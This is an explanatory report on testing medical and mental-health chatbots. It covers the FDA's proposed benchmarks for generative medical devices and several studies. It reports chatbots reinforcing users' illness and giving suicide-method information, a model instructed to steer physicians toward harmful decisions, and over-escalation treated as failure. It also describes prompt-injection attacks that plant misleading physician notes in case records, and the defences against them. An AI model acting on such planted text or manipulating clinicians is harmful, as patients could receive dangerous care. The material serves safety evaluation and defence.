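Two of the attacks on Kearns's application were written as physicians' notes giving a probability of Covid-19. They passed the filter and succeeded against all five models in both designs.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this kind of text in systems where several agents play clinicians and discuss a case. They inserted into the case record one passage that argued for a wrong answer. In one such system, the attack overturned 27% of previously correct answers when the agents ran on the open model Qwen3.8 27B and 61% when they ran on Llama 3.3 70B. With a single Llama model instead of a group, it overturned 52%. Discussion gave no reliable protection because every agent read the same altered record.

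The best existing defences stopped passages that gave the model orders. But a note reporting the consensus of a specialist team, which contained no order for a filter to detect, still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The misleading text in MedQA-Followup was similar, and it changed correct answers without any attacker. Two of the detectors also withheld an answer whenever they flagged a record, so an attacker could use them to deny a patient any advice.

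Sakib and colleagues' own defence separates a record's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from its judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A model then checks whether the findings support each judgment, and the software removes any unsupported judgments. This cut the attack's success rate on exam questions to between 4% and 7%. Against an attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the answers, the rate was 27% to 35%.

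The defence also makes correct notes less helpful. On the hardest questions, adding a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence but only to 52% with it, because the checking model often could not confirm the note. The defence also assumes the findings are correct, so it would miss a falsified laboratory value. For results that come from an instrument or a separate program, Kearns proposes that ordinary software copy the values into the report after the model has finished writing, but this has not been tested.

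Many products rely on a clinician to catch harmful output that other safeguards miss. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 225 physicians, in which a model instructed to steer them towards harm raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the model, 141 reported nothing unusual.

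## Long conversations with simulated patients in mental health

A chatbot can cause harm by being agreeable to someone who is unwell, even when the conversation contains no planted text. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they are invincible. Responding with friendly curiosity, which would suit most users' enthusiasms, could strengthen this dangerous belief.

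The risk often becomes visible only over several messages. A question about medicine doses means something different if the same person wrote an hour earlier that they would rather not wake up. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA-MH* that a reply that is safe once can become harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the risk. A tester who reads each exchange separately could therefore rate every reply as safe even though the conversation ends badly.

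### An audit of 810 conversations

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, their term for conversations in which a chatbot's supportiveness reinforces the process that keeps a person ill. For example, someone with insecure attachment fears abandonment, and a chatbot that promises always to be there may make that person more dependent on it.

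Three psychiatrists on the team wrote the simulated patients. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims:

- **Vulnerabilities:** depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment.
- **Aims:** having a belief confirmed, getting permission or help for a risky action, being reassured, relying on the chatbot emotionally, playing down symptoms, and glorifying an extreme mental state.

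Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 patients three times with each of nine chatbots. It received a description of the patient and instructions to draw out an unsafe reply while staying in character. It was not allowed to ask directly for instructions on self-harm, violence or crime, so that any failure would come from the chatbot's own behaviour. A conversation ended when Claude judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. The median length was eight exchanges.

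The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024 or 2025. The team used the companies' APIs, so the results don't reflect the system prompts, filters and memory of the consumer products.

Two model graders scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 39 measures, 13 of which concerned mental health. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones. Scoring exchanges separately lets researchers compare early and late replies, but it can miss harm that comes from repetition.

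### Did clinicians agree with the scores?

Twenty-seven doctors, recruited online, rated 375 of the exchanges. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the grader's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The grader agreed with the doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other, but this is a low standard. A correlation of 0.49 means that one rating accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The sample also contained roughly equal numbers of exchanges from all ten score levels, and so many extreme cases tend to raise the correlation. Seventeen of the doctors did not disclose a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist.

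The evidence on whole conversations is stronger. A psychiatrist on the team scored 270 of them, and the intraclass correlation between those scores and the grader's was 0.73. But the psychiatrist had also helped write the patient profiles, so an outsider might have agreed less with the grader. Scores from a second grader, GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.91 with those of Claude Opus 4.5.

### What went wrong, and when

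A reply scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour in two of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at least 483 of the 720 (67%) with the other chatbots. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Grok 4 had the worst average score.

Because Claude models had played the patients and graded the replies, the team audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average concern score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5, the next best model, received in the original audit. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that using related models did not explain Claude's lead. However, the 1.9 and the 3.02 come from different simulated patients and graders, so a fair comparison would require GPT-5 to audit the other chatbots too. In a separate check, models also gave their own replies lower concern scores than other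 graders did.

Conversations with patients vulnerable to psychosis or mania had the highest concern scores, and those with OCD patients had the lowest. Among the simulated patients' aims, glorifying extreme states, emotional reliance and risky actions led to the most concerning replies, and seeking reassurance led to the least concerning. The low scores for reassurance may not mean the replies were safe, because repeated reassurance can keep OCD going. The chatbots may have handled these patients well, or the grader may have mistaken a harmful pattern for kindness. The 27 doctors saw only single exchanges, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right.

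Simulated users without a mental-health vulnerability had the same six aims but received significantly less concerning replies, so the aims alone do not explain the failures.

Concern scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout and some worsened gradually. In others the chatbot failed early and stayed unsafe, or failed and then recovered. The rise alone does not prove that long conversations weaken safeguards, because the simulated patient was also pushing the chatbot to fail.

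The team therefore changed single messages in 482 conversations, around the first reply that scored 7 or more. When they made the patient's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's new reply was much safer. When they instead replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, its replies over the next five exchanges scored about 0.4 points lower, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading. The effect is small on a ten-point scale, but it suggests that one bad reply makes the next ones worse. A product that caught and rewrote the first bad reply could also improve the rest of the conversation.

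### VERA-MH: a test of responses to suicide risk

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. Spring Health, a US mental-health company, leads the project and publishes the code, so any developer can run it. The current version has 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and ten at no risk. Other details vary at random, including age, money worries, isolation and how openly the person discloses suicidal thoughts. The developers left out race and withheld names from the model playing the patient to make stereotypes less likely.

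The grader answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, in five areas: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, is supportive, and is clear about the limits of AI. Within each area, the questions about the most serious faults come first. The first fault found determines whether that area is rated "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the grader finds no fault. A developer can see which fault decided the rating, but not any further faults in the same area.

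Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the grader with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, using an earlier version with ten personas. Six Spring Health clinicians rated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three clinicians rating each one. The table compares this test with the audit.

| | 810-conversation audit | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 30, with instructions to draw out unsafe replies | 100, with instructions to play the persona accurately |
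| Maximum length | 10 exchanges | 30 turns |
| Scoring | 1 to 10 on each measure | Four ratings, including "not relevant", in each of five areas |
| Agreement between clinicians | Correlation of 0.41 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 |
| Agreement between clinicians and grader | Correlation of 0.49 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It isn't directly comparable with a correlation, but VERA-MH's clinicians do seem to have agreed much more than the psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied, even though those psychiatrists shared a rubric. Narrow questions and training probably helped VERA-MH's clinicians agree, and their shared employer may have given them similar habits.

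The most common disagreement among VERA-MH's clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to one question can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. The model graders missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "high potential for harm", depending on the model. These figures apply to the ten-persona version of the test, which the developers have since changed.

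Most of the serious failures were omissions. According to the grader, the chatbot failed to find out whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe in half of the 90 conversations. It gave information about suicide methods in two conversations. A test that only looked for harmful content would have missed most of these failures.

VERA-MH evaluates only the text of the replies. It would not have detected the missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, for instance.

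### A 1% failure rate over 40 turns

Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 40 turns is

1 − 0.99^40

or about 33%. In real conversations, the figure could be much lower or much higher.

Fewer conversations contain a failure if failures cluster. Suppose one conversation in ten has a 10% failure rate at each turn, perhaps because the user is manic, and the rest never fail. The average is still 1% per reply, but only about 10% of conversations contain a failure. If the same 1% of conversations failed at every turn, only 1% would contain a failure. The audit provides evidence of clustering, since repeated conversations between the same patient and chatbot received similar scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.75).

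Failures could also be spread across more conversations than chance would produce, for example if a chatbot becomes more careful after making a mistake. Even then, no more than 40% of conversations could contain a failure, because 40 turns with a 1% failure rate per turn produce an average of 0.4 failures per conversation.

A bigger problem is that the failure rate may rise during a conversation, and a tester who measures it only on opening messages would miss the increase. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per turn, it reaches 4.9% at the 40th turn, and the chance of at least one failure over the 40 turns is about 70%.

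Conversation length can also depend on the user's risk. Someone who finds the chatbot useless may leave after two messages, while someone who relies on it may write for hours, so the longest conversations may involve some of the most vulnerable users. For these reasons, testers should report the failure rate at each turn and the share of conversations with at least one failure.

### OpenAI's warning and its later tests

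In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but break its safety rules many messages later. OpenAI gave no failure rate, but it had little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. The audit's conversations had at most ten exchanges, which is too few to test for this decline.

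Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues put this at roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of difficult long conversations, but did not say whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If 95% of replies are safe and failures are independent, only 13% of 40-turn conversations would be free of failures.

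Automated scores for difficult mental-health conversations rose from 27% to 92% between the August and October versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the October version than from GPT-4o, which is a smaller improvement but is measured against a different model. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. If half of the replies were undesired, two clinicians guessing at random would agree on 50%.

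OpenAI typically built these earlier tests from very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. This is a good way to see whether a new model can recover from a bad start. But the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the conversation can't get worse in response to what the new model writes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a newer test, on which GPT-5.5 later did worse than GPT-5.4. An adversarial simulated user responds to the model, and the grader checks each of the model's replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules. The first column comes from a separate set, reported with GPT-5.6, of difficult self-harm conversations with fixed user messages.

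| Model | Self-harm, fixed messages | Self-harm, simulated user | Mental health, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7 | 97.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5 | 85.6 | 99.1 |

On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher for safety than GPT-5.5 with fixed messages but slightly lower with simulated users. Its own score was nine points lower with simulated users than with fixed messages, while the difference for GPT-5.4 was only one point. The two tests use different conversations, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

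These are percentages of replies, so they don't show how many simulated users received an unsafe answer. If 14.4% of replies fail, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, about 79% of ten-reply conversations would contain a failure if replies were independent. The true figure could be from 14% to 100%, depending on how failures cluster. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the share of conversations without a failure.

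In May 2026, OpenAI extended its work to risks that build up across separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. The latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In tests across several chats, safe responses on the same topics improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

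The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later chat. VERA-MH would not detect such an error because it evaluates each conversation separately.

### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

Simulated patients may be more articulate, more cooperative or more extreme than real people. Early versions of VERA-MH had the first two problems. The simulated patients wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time, sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions so that the patients' language matched their personas and they could leave when the chatbot was no longer useful. Many then left in apparent frustration. The patients' messages are now on average between a seventh and two-fifths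 as long as the chatbot's, which is more plausible but does not prove that the patients are realistic.

Clinicians gave the earlier VERA-MH patients an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. Their main complaint was repetition. In the 810-conversation audit, doctors gave an average of 4.15 and judged only 1% of messages clearly artificial, but they saw one exchange at a time and so couldn't see repetition across a whole conversation.

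Clinicians may also be poor judges of whether a simulated patient is realistic. They know how patients talk to therapists, but Belli and colleagues note that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

The evidence on whether simulated patients are too cooperative is mixed. Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate how openly each simulated patient disclosed suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' ratings matched the patient's instructions only 36.5% of the time, but the patients were about as likely to disclose too little as too much. The mismatch is still a problem because a test needs to reliably include patients who reveal little, who are the hardest to recognise.

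In the same study, clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the simulated patients' instructions in 72% of cases, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches the patient seemed less at risk than intended. These results give little support to the objection that simulated patients are too extreme. The objection is stronger for the 810-conversation audit and OpenAI's tests, where the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail, so the failure rates from those tests should not be taken as rates for ordinary users.

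The low rate of unsafe replies in ordinary use does not show that the simulations exaggerate the danger, because few ordinary messages concern suicide. Using data from real conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.0027% of GPT-5.4's replies in ordinary use would break its self-harm rules, compared with 2.3% in the simulated conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all the unsafe replies followed such messages, about 5% of the replies to those messages would be unsafe, a higher rate than in the simulations. The true rate is probably lower, since some unsafe replies must follow other messages. The comparison is also rough because the two OpenAI estimates come from different months and models.

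Realism ratings and rough calculations cannot replace a direct comparison of simulated and real conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that benchmark results may not hold in actual use, where conversations are typically longer and more varied, and cite an analysis of 20,000 real conversations in support. Bentley and colleagues do not yet know whether VERA-MH's results apply to real users, and propose scoring real and simulated conversations in the same way. Such a study would have to match the conversations by level of risk, because real ones rarely involve suicide.

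Testing an unproven chatbot on people in crisis would be unethical. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a compromise in which researchers based simulated scenarios on real participants' answers from an earlier study. This makes the patient's opening account more realistic, but a model still has to invent the patient's reactions to the chatbot's replies.

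## The US regulator's proposal for testing generative medical devices

Companies and researchers chose the tests described so far themselves. On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked the public whether it should expect similar tests from makers of medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. It asked this in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

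Binding expectations could be years away. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. The proposal also covers only medical devices. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots are not currently under the FDA's authority, so a consumer product like ChatGPT Health might never undergo these tests.

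### Two advisory meetings

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met to discuss generative AI on 20 and 21 November 2024. The FDA held sessions on measuring performance and managing risk, with topics including repeatability, error rates and stress testing (deliberately pushing a device towards failure). Panel members debated who should be responsible for generative AI devices. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, some thought responsibility might lie with manufacturers or health systems, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all.

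In November 2025 the FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot for depression. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to rate each function of a device on how independently it acts and on the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions provide information without steering the user, such as a cardiovascular risk score. The next levels, in increasing order of independence, are functions that give information directing the user towards an action, functions that act under a clinician's supervision, and functions that act without supervision.

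Innolitics lists some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the device only gives information. A device that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a function's rating. The same output may be rated higher for a patient, who often cannot check it, than for a clinician. The FDA would also judge a chatbot by how its conversations realistically develop. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights conversations that become more directive as they go on. A company could sell a chatbot as a source of general heart information, but the chatbot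 would be directing action once it told a user with chest pain what to do.

### The ten elements

A function's risk would determine how much evidence the developer has to provide. That evidence starts with benchmarking, the FDA's term for large-scale testing without patients. The proposal has ten elements, and each developer would test those that fit the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | Elements |
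|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating danger; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge; gathering information; calculations and measurements; communication |
| Generalisability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility; performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic devices only | Planning, noticing tool errors, and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

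**Recognising and escalating danger** includes how long a device takes to escalate as a case develops. To measure this, clinicians can mark the point in each test conversation where the facts first justify an emergency call. The delay is the number of replies from that point until the device advises making that call. If the man mentions his chest pain at the ninth turn and the device recommends an ambulance at the eleventh, it is two replies late, even though a grader who read only the last reply would pass it. The FDA also wants to know whether the device resists giving too much reassurance, for example when the man asks it to agree that the pain is probably nothing.

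**Staying within scope** covers adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift from the device's purpose. Over-refusal also counts as a failure. The test plan has to make an exception for emergencies, as with the booking assistant.

**Robustness** covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. Of these, the experiments described above cover input order the least. Five facts about the man's pain can come in 120 orders, so a tester would use a sample of them in which the most alarming fact sometimes comes first and sometimes last. Reordering the facts has to leave their meaning intact, which it would not do if "The pain started after I took the tablet" became "I took the tablet after the pain started."

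The FDA wants developers to run these tests on the deployed configuration. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that this is because benchmark results for the foundation model alone are unlikely to show that a device is competent. For example, testing only the foundation model could not have revealed ChatGPT Health's erratic crisis banner.

### Why too much caution also fails

The FDA counts sending everyone to the emergency department as harm. Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot about chest pain, and 500 of them need emergency care. One chatbot recognises 495 of the 500 but also sends 30% of the other 9,500, or 2,850 people, to the emergency department. A second chatbot sends everyone, so it catches five more emergencies but also sends 6,650 more people who don't need to go.

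Someone has to decide whether catching those five is worth so many needless visits. A test that counted only missed emergencies would always rank the second chatbot higher.

### Pass marks and judges

Under the proposal, a device's developer would set the methods and acceptance criteria before testing, so that it could not choose a pass mark to fit the results. Scoring rubrics would be drawn from clinical guidelines or approved by experts, and the people applying them would be independent of the developers of both the device and its foundation model.

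The FDA says this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". HealthBench's standard setup uses an OpenAI model as the grader, so it would not be good enough for a device built on an OpenAI model. Innolitics adds that the developer should check a model grader against a sample of cases graded by people. That seems right, though Innolitics sells this kind of grading system and has lobbied the FDA since 2024 to accept it.

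Independent graders can still disagree, as Jafari and colleagues found with psychiatrists. Developers should therefore also set a minimum level of agreement in advance and rewrite any criterion on which graders fall below it.

Open-ended answers also need something to be compared with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a clinician panel or the performance of a median clinician, and asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would get without the device. Suppose a panel decides that 100 test patients all need an ambulance. The median clinician would recommend one for 90 of them, and 70 of the patients would have called one without advice. A device that recommends an ambulance for 93 does worse than the panel, slightly better than the median clinician, and much better than no advice. The developer could truthfully report any of these comparisons, so it needs to choose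 one before seeing the results.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use. It therefore proposes clinical confirmation, in five forms that increase in rigour and in patients' exposure to the device:

1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on past patients' data, with synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
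2. **Shadow deployment** runs it alongside current care but hides its outputs from everyone involved.
3. **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors.
4. **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge how it handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the device.
5. **A prospective study** follows patients who use the device, and may assign them to it at random.

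A low-risk device might need only one of the simpler forms, and the FDA does not expect a prospective study every time.

Retrospective and shadow tests work less well for a chatbot than for software that reads X-rays, because an X-ray is the same whichever program reads it, while a patient's answers depend on the questions asked. If a chatbot shadows a nurse on a telephone line, the patient hears only the nurse's questions. The test can show whether the chatbot's next reply would have been safe, but not how the conversation would have gone if the chatbot had conducted it. Actors playing patients can answer whatever the chatbot asks, although they may not behave like real patients.

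A different problem with prospective studies is that emergencies are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned a possible heart attack, a study would need about 300,000 conversations to include 300 such cases. Actors and past emergency calls would provide much more evidence about failures in emergencies for the same effort.

In some cases, the FDA would test the clinician and the device together, because many people will use the device that way. This test is stricter than it sounds, because clinicians may not notice when a device misleads them. In the experiment in which a model steered physicians towards harmful decisions, most of those it misled noticed nothing unusual.

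### Retesting after an update

The pre-release results would serve as a baseline. Developers would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model or how the device is built. The FDA also suggests that independent clinicians review samples of real conversations and that developers watch for drift, a gradual change in the users, the data or the device's performance.

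The foundation model's developer can cause such a change without the device maker doing anything. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that third-party models can alter what a device refuses, as Anthropic's retrained classifier did for biology questions. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect these updates. It also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would confidentially give the agency information such as known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. The agency acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details.

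A retest should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old and new versions each fail ten of 1,000 cases. If they fail different cases, ten patients who used to get safe advice no longer do, even though the failure rate is unchanged. The tester should run the cases where the results differ several more times on both versions, because some of the differences will be due to chance.

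Innolitics has proposed running the tests every night, which would catch an unannounced change quickly but also produce false alarms. If chance alone sets off the alarm on 1% of nights, there is a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating a failed test immediately, and acting only if it fails again, cuts that chance to about 4% if the two runs are independent.

### A plan for the chest-pain case

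The man's chatbot belongs near the top of the FDA's risk chart because it speaks directly to patients, tells them what to do, and could cause a death if it is wrong. The agency has not published a test plan for such a product. The table shows what one could look like.

| Part of the plan | What the tester does | What the developer commits to in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Presents the symptoms at the first turn, at the ninth, and spread over several turns | Emergency advice in the first reply after the facts justify it, with no later retraction |
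| Avoiding over-escalation | Mixes in chest-pain cases that clinicians agree can wait | A maximum share of these patients sent to hospital |
| Staying within scope | Has the man keep refusing hospital, and plants an instruction in an uploaded record to play down his symptoms | The same advice, and normal answers to his harmless questions about cholesterol |
| Robustness | Repeats, rewords, reorders and lengthens the conversation | A maximum failure rate for each kind of change, and for the worst single case |
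| Grading | Uses outside clinicians for the critical replies and another company's model for the rest | A minimum level of agreement between them |
| Clinical confirmation | Replays past emergency calls, then has actors play patients who disclose little | A comparison with triage nurses on the same cases |
| Retesting | Repeats all the critical cases after any change to the model, prompt, filters or interface | Withdrawal of the update if a critical case newly fails on repeated runs |

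Most of this testing is cheap because a developer could run the first four parts automatically in a day or so. The expensive steps are agreeing on the right answers beforehand and paying clinicians to read the replies.

The table's rule of withdrawing an update after one new critical failure is debatable, because it could block a version that is safer overall. A developer might prefer to allow an update that fixes many more failures than it causes, but it should commit to that choice before seeing which patients would be worse off.

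### The case for testing competence

The FDA calls its proposal a competency-based approach and models it on the way medicine licenses doctors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A generative device accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.
2. Doctors also face situations that no exam covers. Medicine examines a sample of their abilities, supervises them, and continues to review their work.
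3. A device's results on a well-chosen sample of tests predict how it will behave in cases nobody has tested.
4. Clinical confirmation shows whether the results hold in practice, and monitoring catches many of the failures that remain.
5. Together, these steps can provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe.

In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that hundreds of patients, healthcare providers and companies responded. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice.

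Exhaustive testing is impossible for generative medical devices, as it is for much ordinary software. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, regards benchmarking as largely a new name for the verification and validation that device makers already do. If so, the FDA would need fewer new rules than the comparison with doctors suggests.

The comparison with doctors is the weakest part of the argument. We can learn a lot about a doctor from an exam because people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can diagnose a heart attack in an exam can also diagnose one from a message full of stray spaces. The MIT experiment showed that language models may not have this consistency. Scale is another difference, because a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, while a model can repeat the same mistake with millions of people.

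The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on 19 October, objects to the word "competency" because it implies general, human-like ability. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use. This is fairly close to the FDA's position, since the agency would choose the elements according to each device's purpose, and its robustness element covers much that medical exams leave untested because human candidates are assumed to have it. The objection is still a good reason not to combine the ten results into one score, because a high result for bedside manner could then offset missed emergencies.

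#### Contaminated benchmarks

Test results can predict how a device will perform on untested cases only if the device was not trained on the test. The FDA warns that public benchmarks suffer from contamination (the questions or answers were in the training data), saturation (nearly every model scores close to the maximum), and cases that do not represent real patients. Contamination can make a device look robust as well as accurate, because a model that has memorised an answer tends to give it on every run.

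A tester can check for this by writing new cases to the same specification. If a device passes 95% of the public cases but only 80% of new ones that clinicians consider equally hard, memorised answers are a likely reason. A better long-term solution is for an independent organisation to keep a set of cases secret, and the FDA has asked for comments on this option. Secret cases would also stop developers from gradually tuning their products to a test they rerun after every update.

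#### Missing thresholds and sample sizes

Covington complains that the FDA does not say how closely it would scrutinize devices in each part of the risk chart, or how the chart relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns against sharp boundaries that would make a company's obligations very different because of a small difference in how it describes its device. It also wants the criteria to count both over-escalation and under-escalation, as the FDA proposes.

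The FDA could set minimum standards for a few emergencies on which clinicians hardly disagree, such as a classic heart attack or stroke, and leave the rest to individual applications. Without these minimums, two companies could preset different criteria for the same task and both report a pass. A single pass mark for every device would make little sense, because advice about chest pain needs a much lower failure rate than advice about poison ivy.

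The Chamber disagrees with the FDA about how patient use should affect a function's risk rating. It argues that a function should not be rated riskier simply because a patient uses it, and that the rating should take account of any qualified person who reviews the output. Tools used by patients do vary in risk, since one that prepares questions for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that immediately changes a dose. But review should lower the rating only if the developer has shown that reviewers catch the errors.

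The FDA also asks how developers should choose sample sizes when a study does not centre on a traditional measure of effectiveness, which Lenz considers the hard part. The number of cases needed depends partly on how often repeated runs of the same case fail together, so a plan that lists only the total number of replies is inadequate.

#### Evidence before or after release

The FDA's most important question is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a device in one population and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept that trade-off in the past.

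The agency is already trying something similar in a pilot programme called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can release products without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

Monitoring finds a failure only after a patient has been exposed to it, and it can be slow. If a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000 and clinicians review 500 random conversations a month, they would need about six months for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 100,000 conversations a month, the device would have given dangerous advice about 600 times by then. Complaints may not speed this up much, because a patient who is wrongly told to stay at home with a heart attack may die before reporting it.

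It is also unclear who will do the work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the FDA's focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

The trade therefore looks reasonable for failures that only real use can reveal, such as those caused by unexpected uses of the device, and for functions that can do limited harm. It is a weak reason to skip testing with repeated runs, paraphrases or planted instructions before release, because those tests cost little and put no patient at risk.

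### What the UpDoc record shows

UpDoc is prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the treatment plan, and the patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device, d-Nav, calculates insulin doses too, but UpDoc also lets patients enter data through conversation.

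It is unclear whether the FDA regards UpDoc as generative AI. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that UpDoc's launch announcement described patient-facing large language models. But in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Both statements could be true if the agency sees UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface.

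The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions neither a language model nor any test with repeated runs, paraphrases or adversarial inputs. The entries for non-clinical performance and clinical studies both read "Not applicable", but the summary describes studies in which patients and clinicians used the device safely, and software testing across the expected uses. UpDoc may have tested robustness in that work, but the summary gives no results that an outsider could check. Innolitics adds that the public record does not identify the model, its version or its settings.

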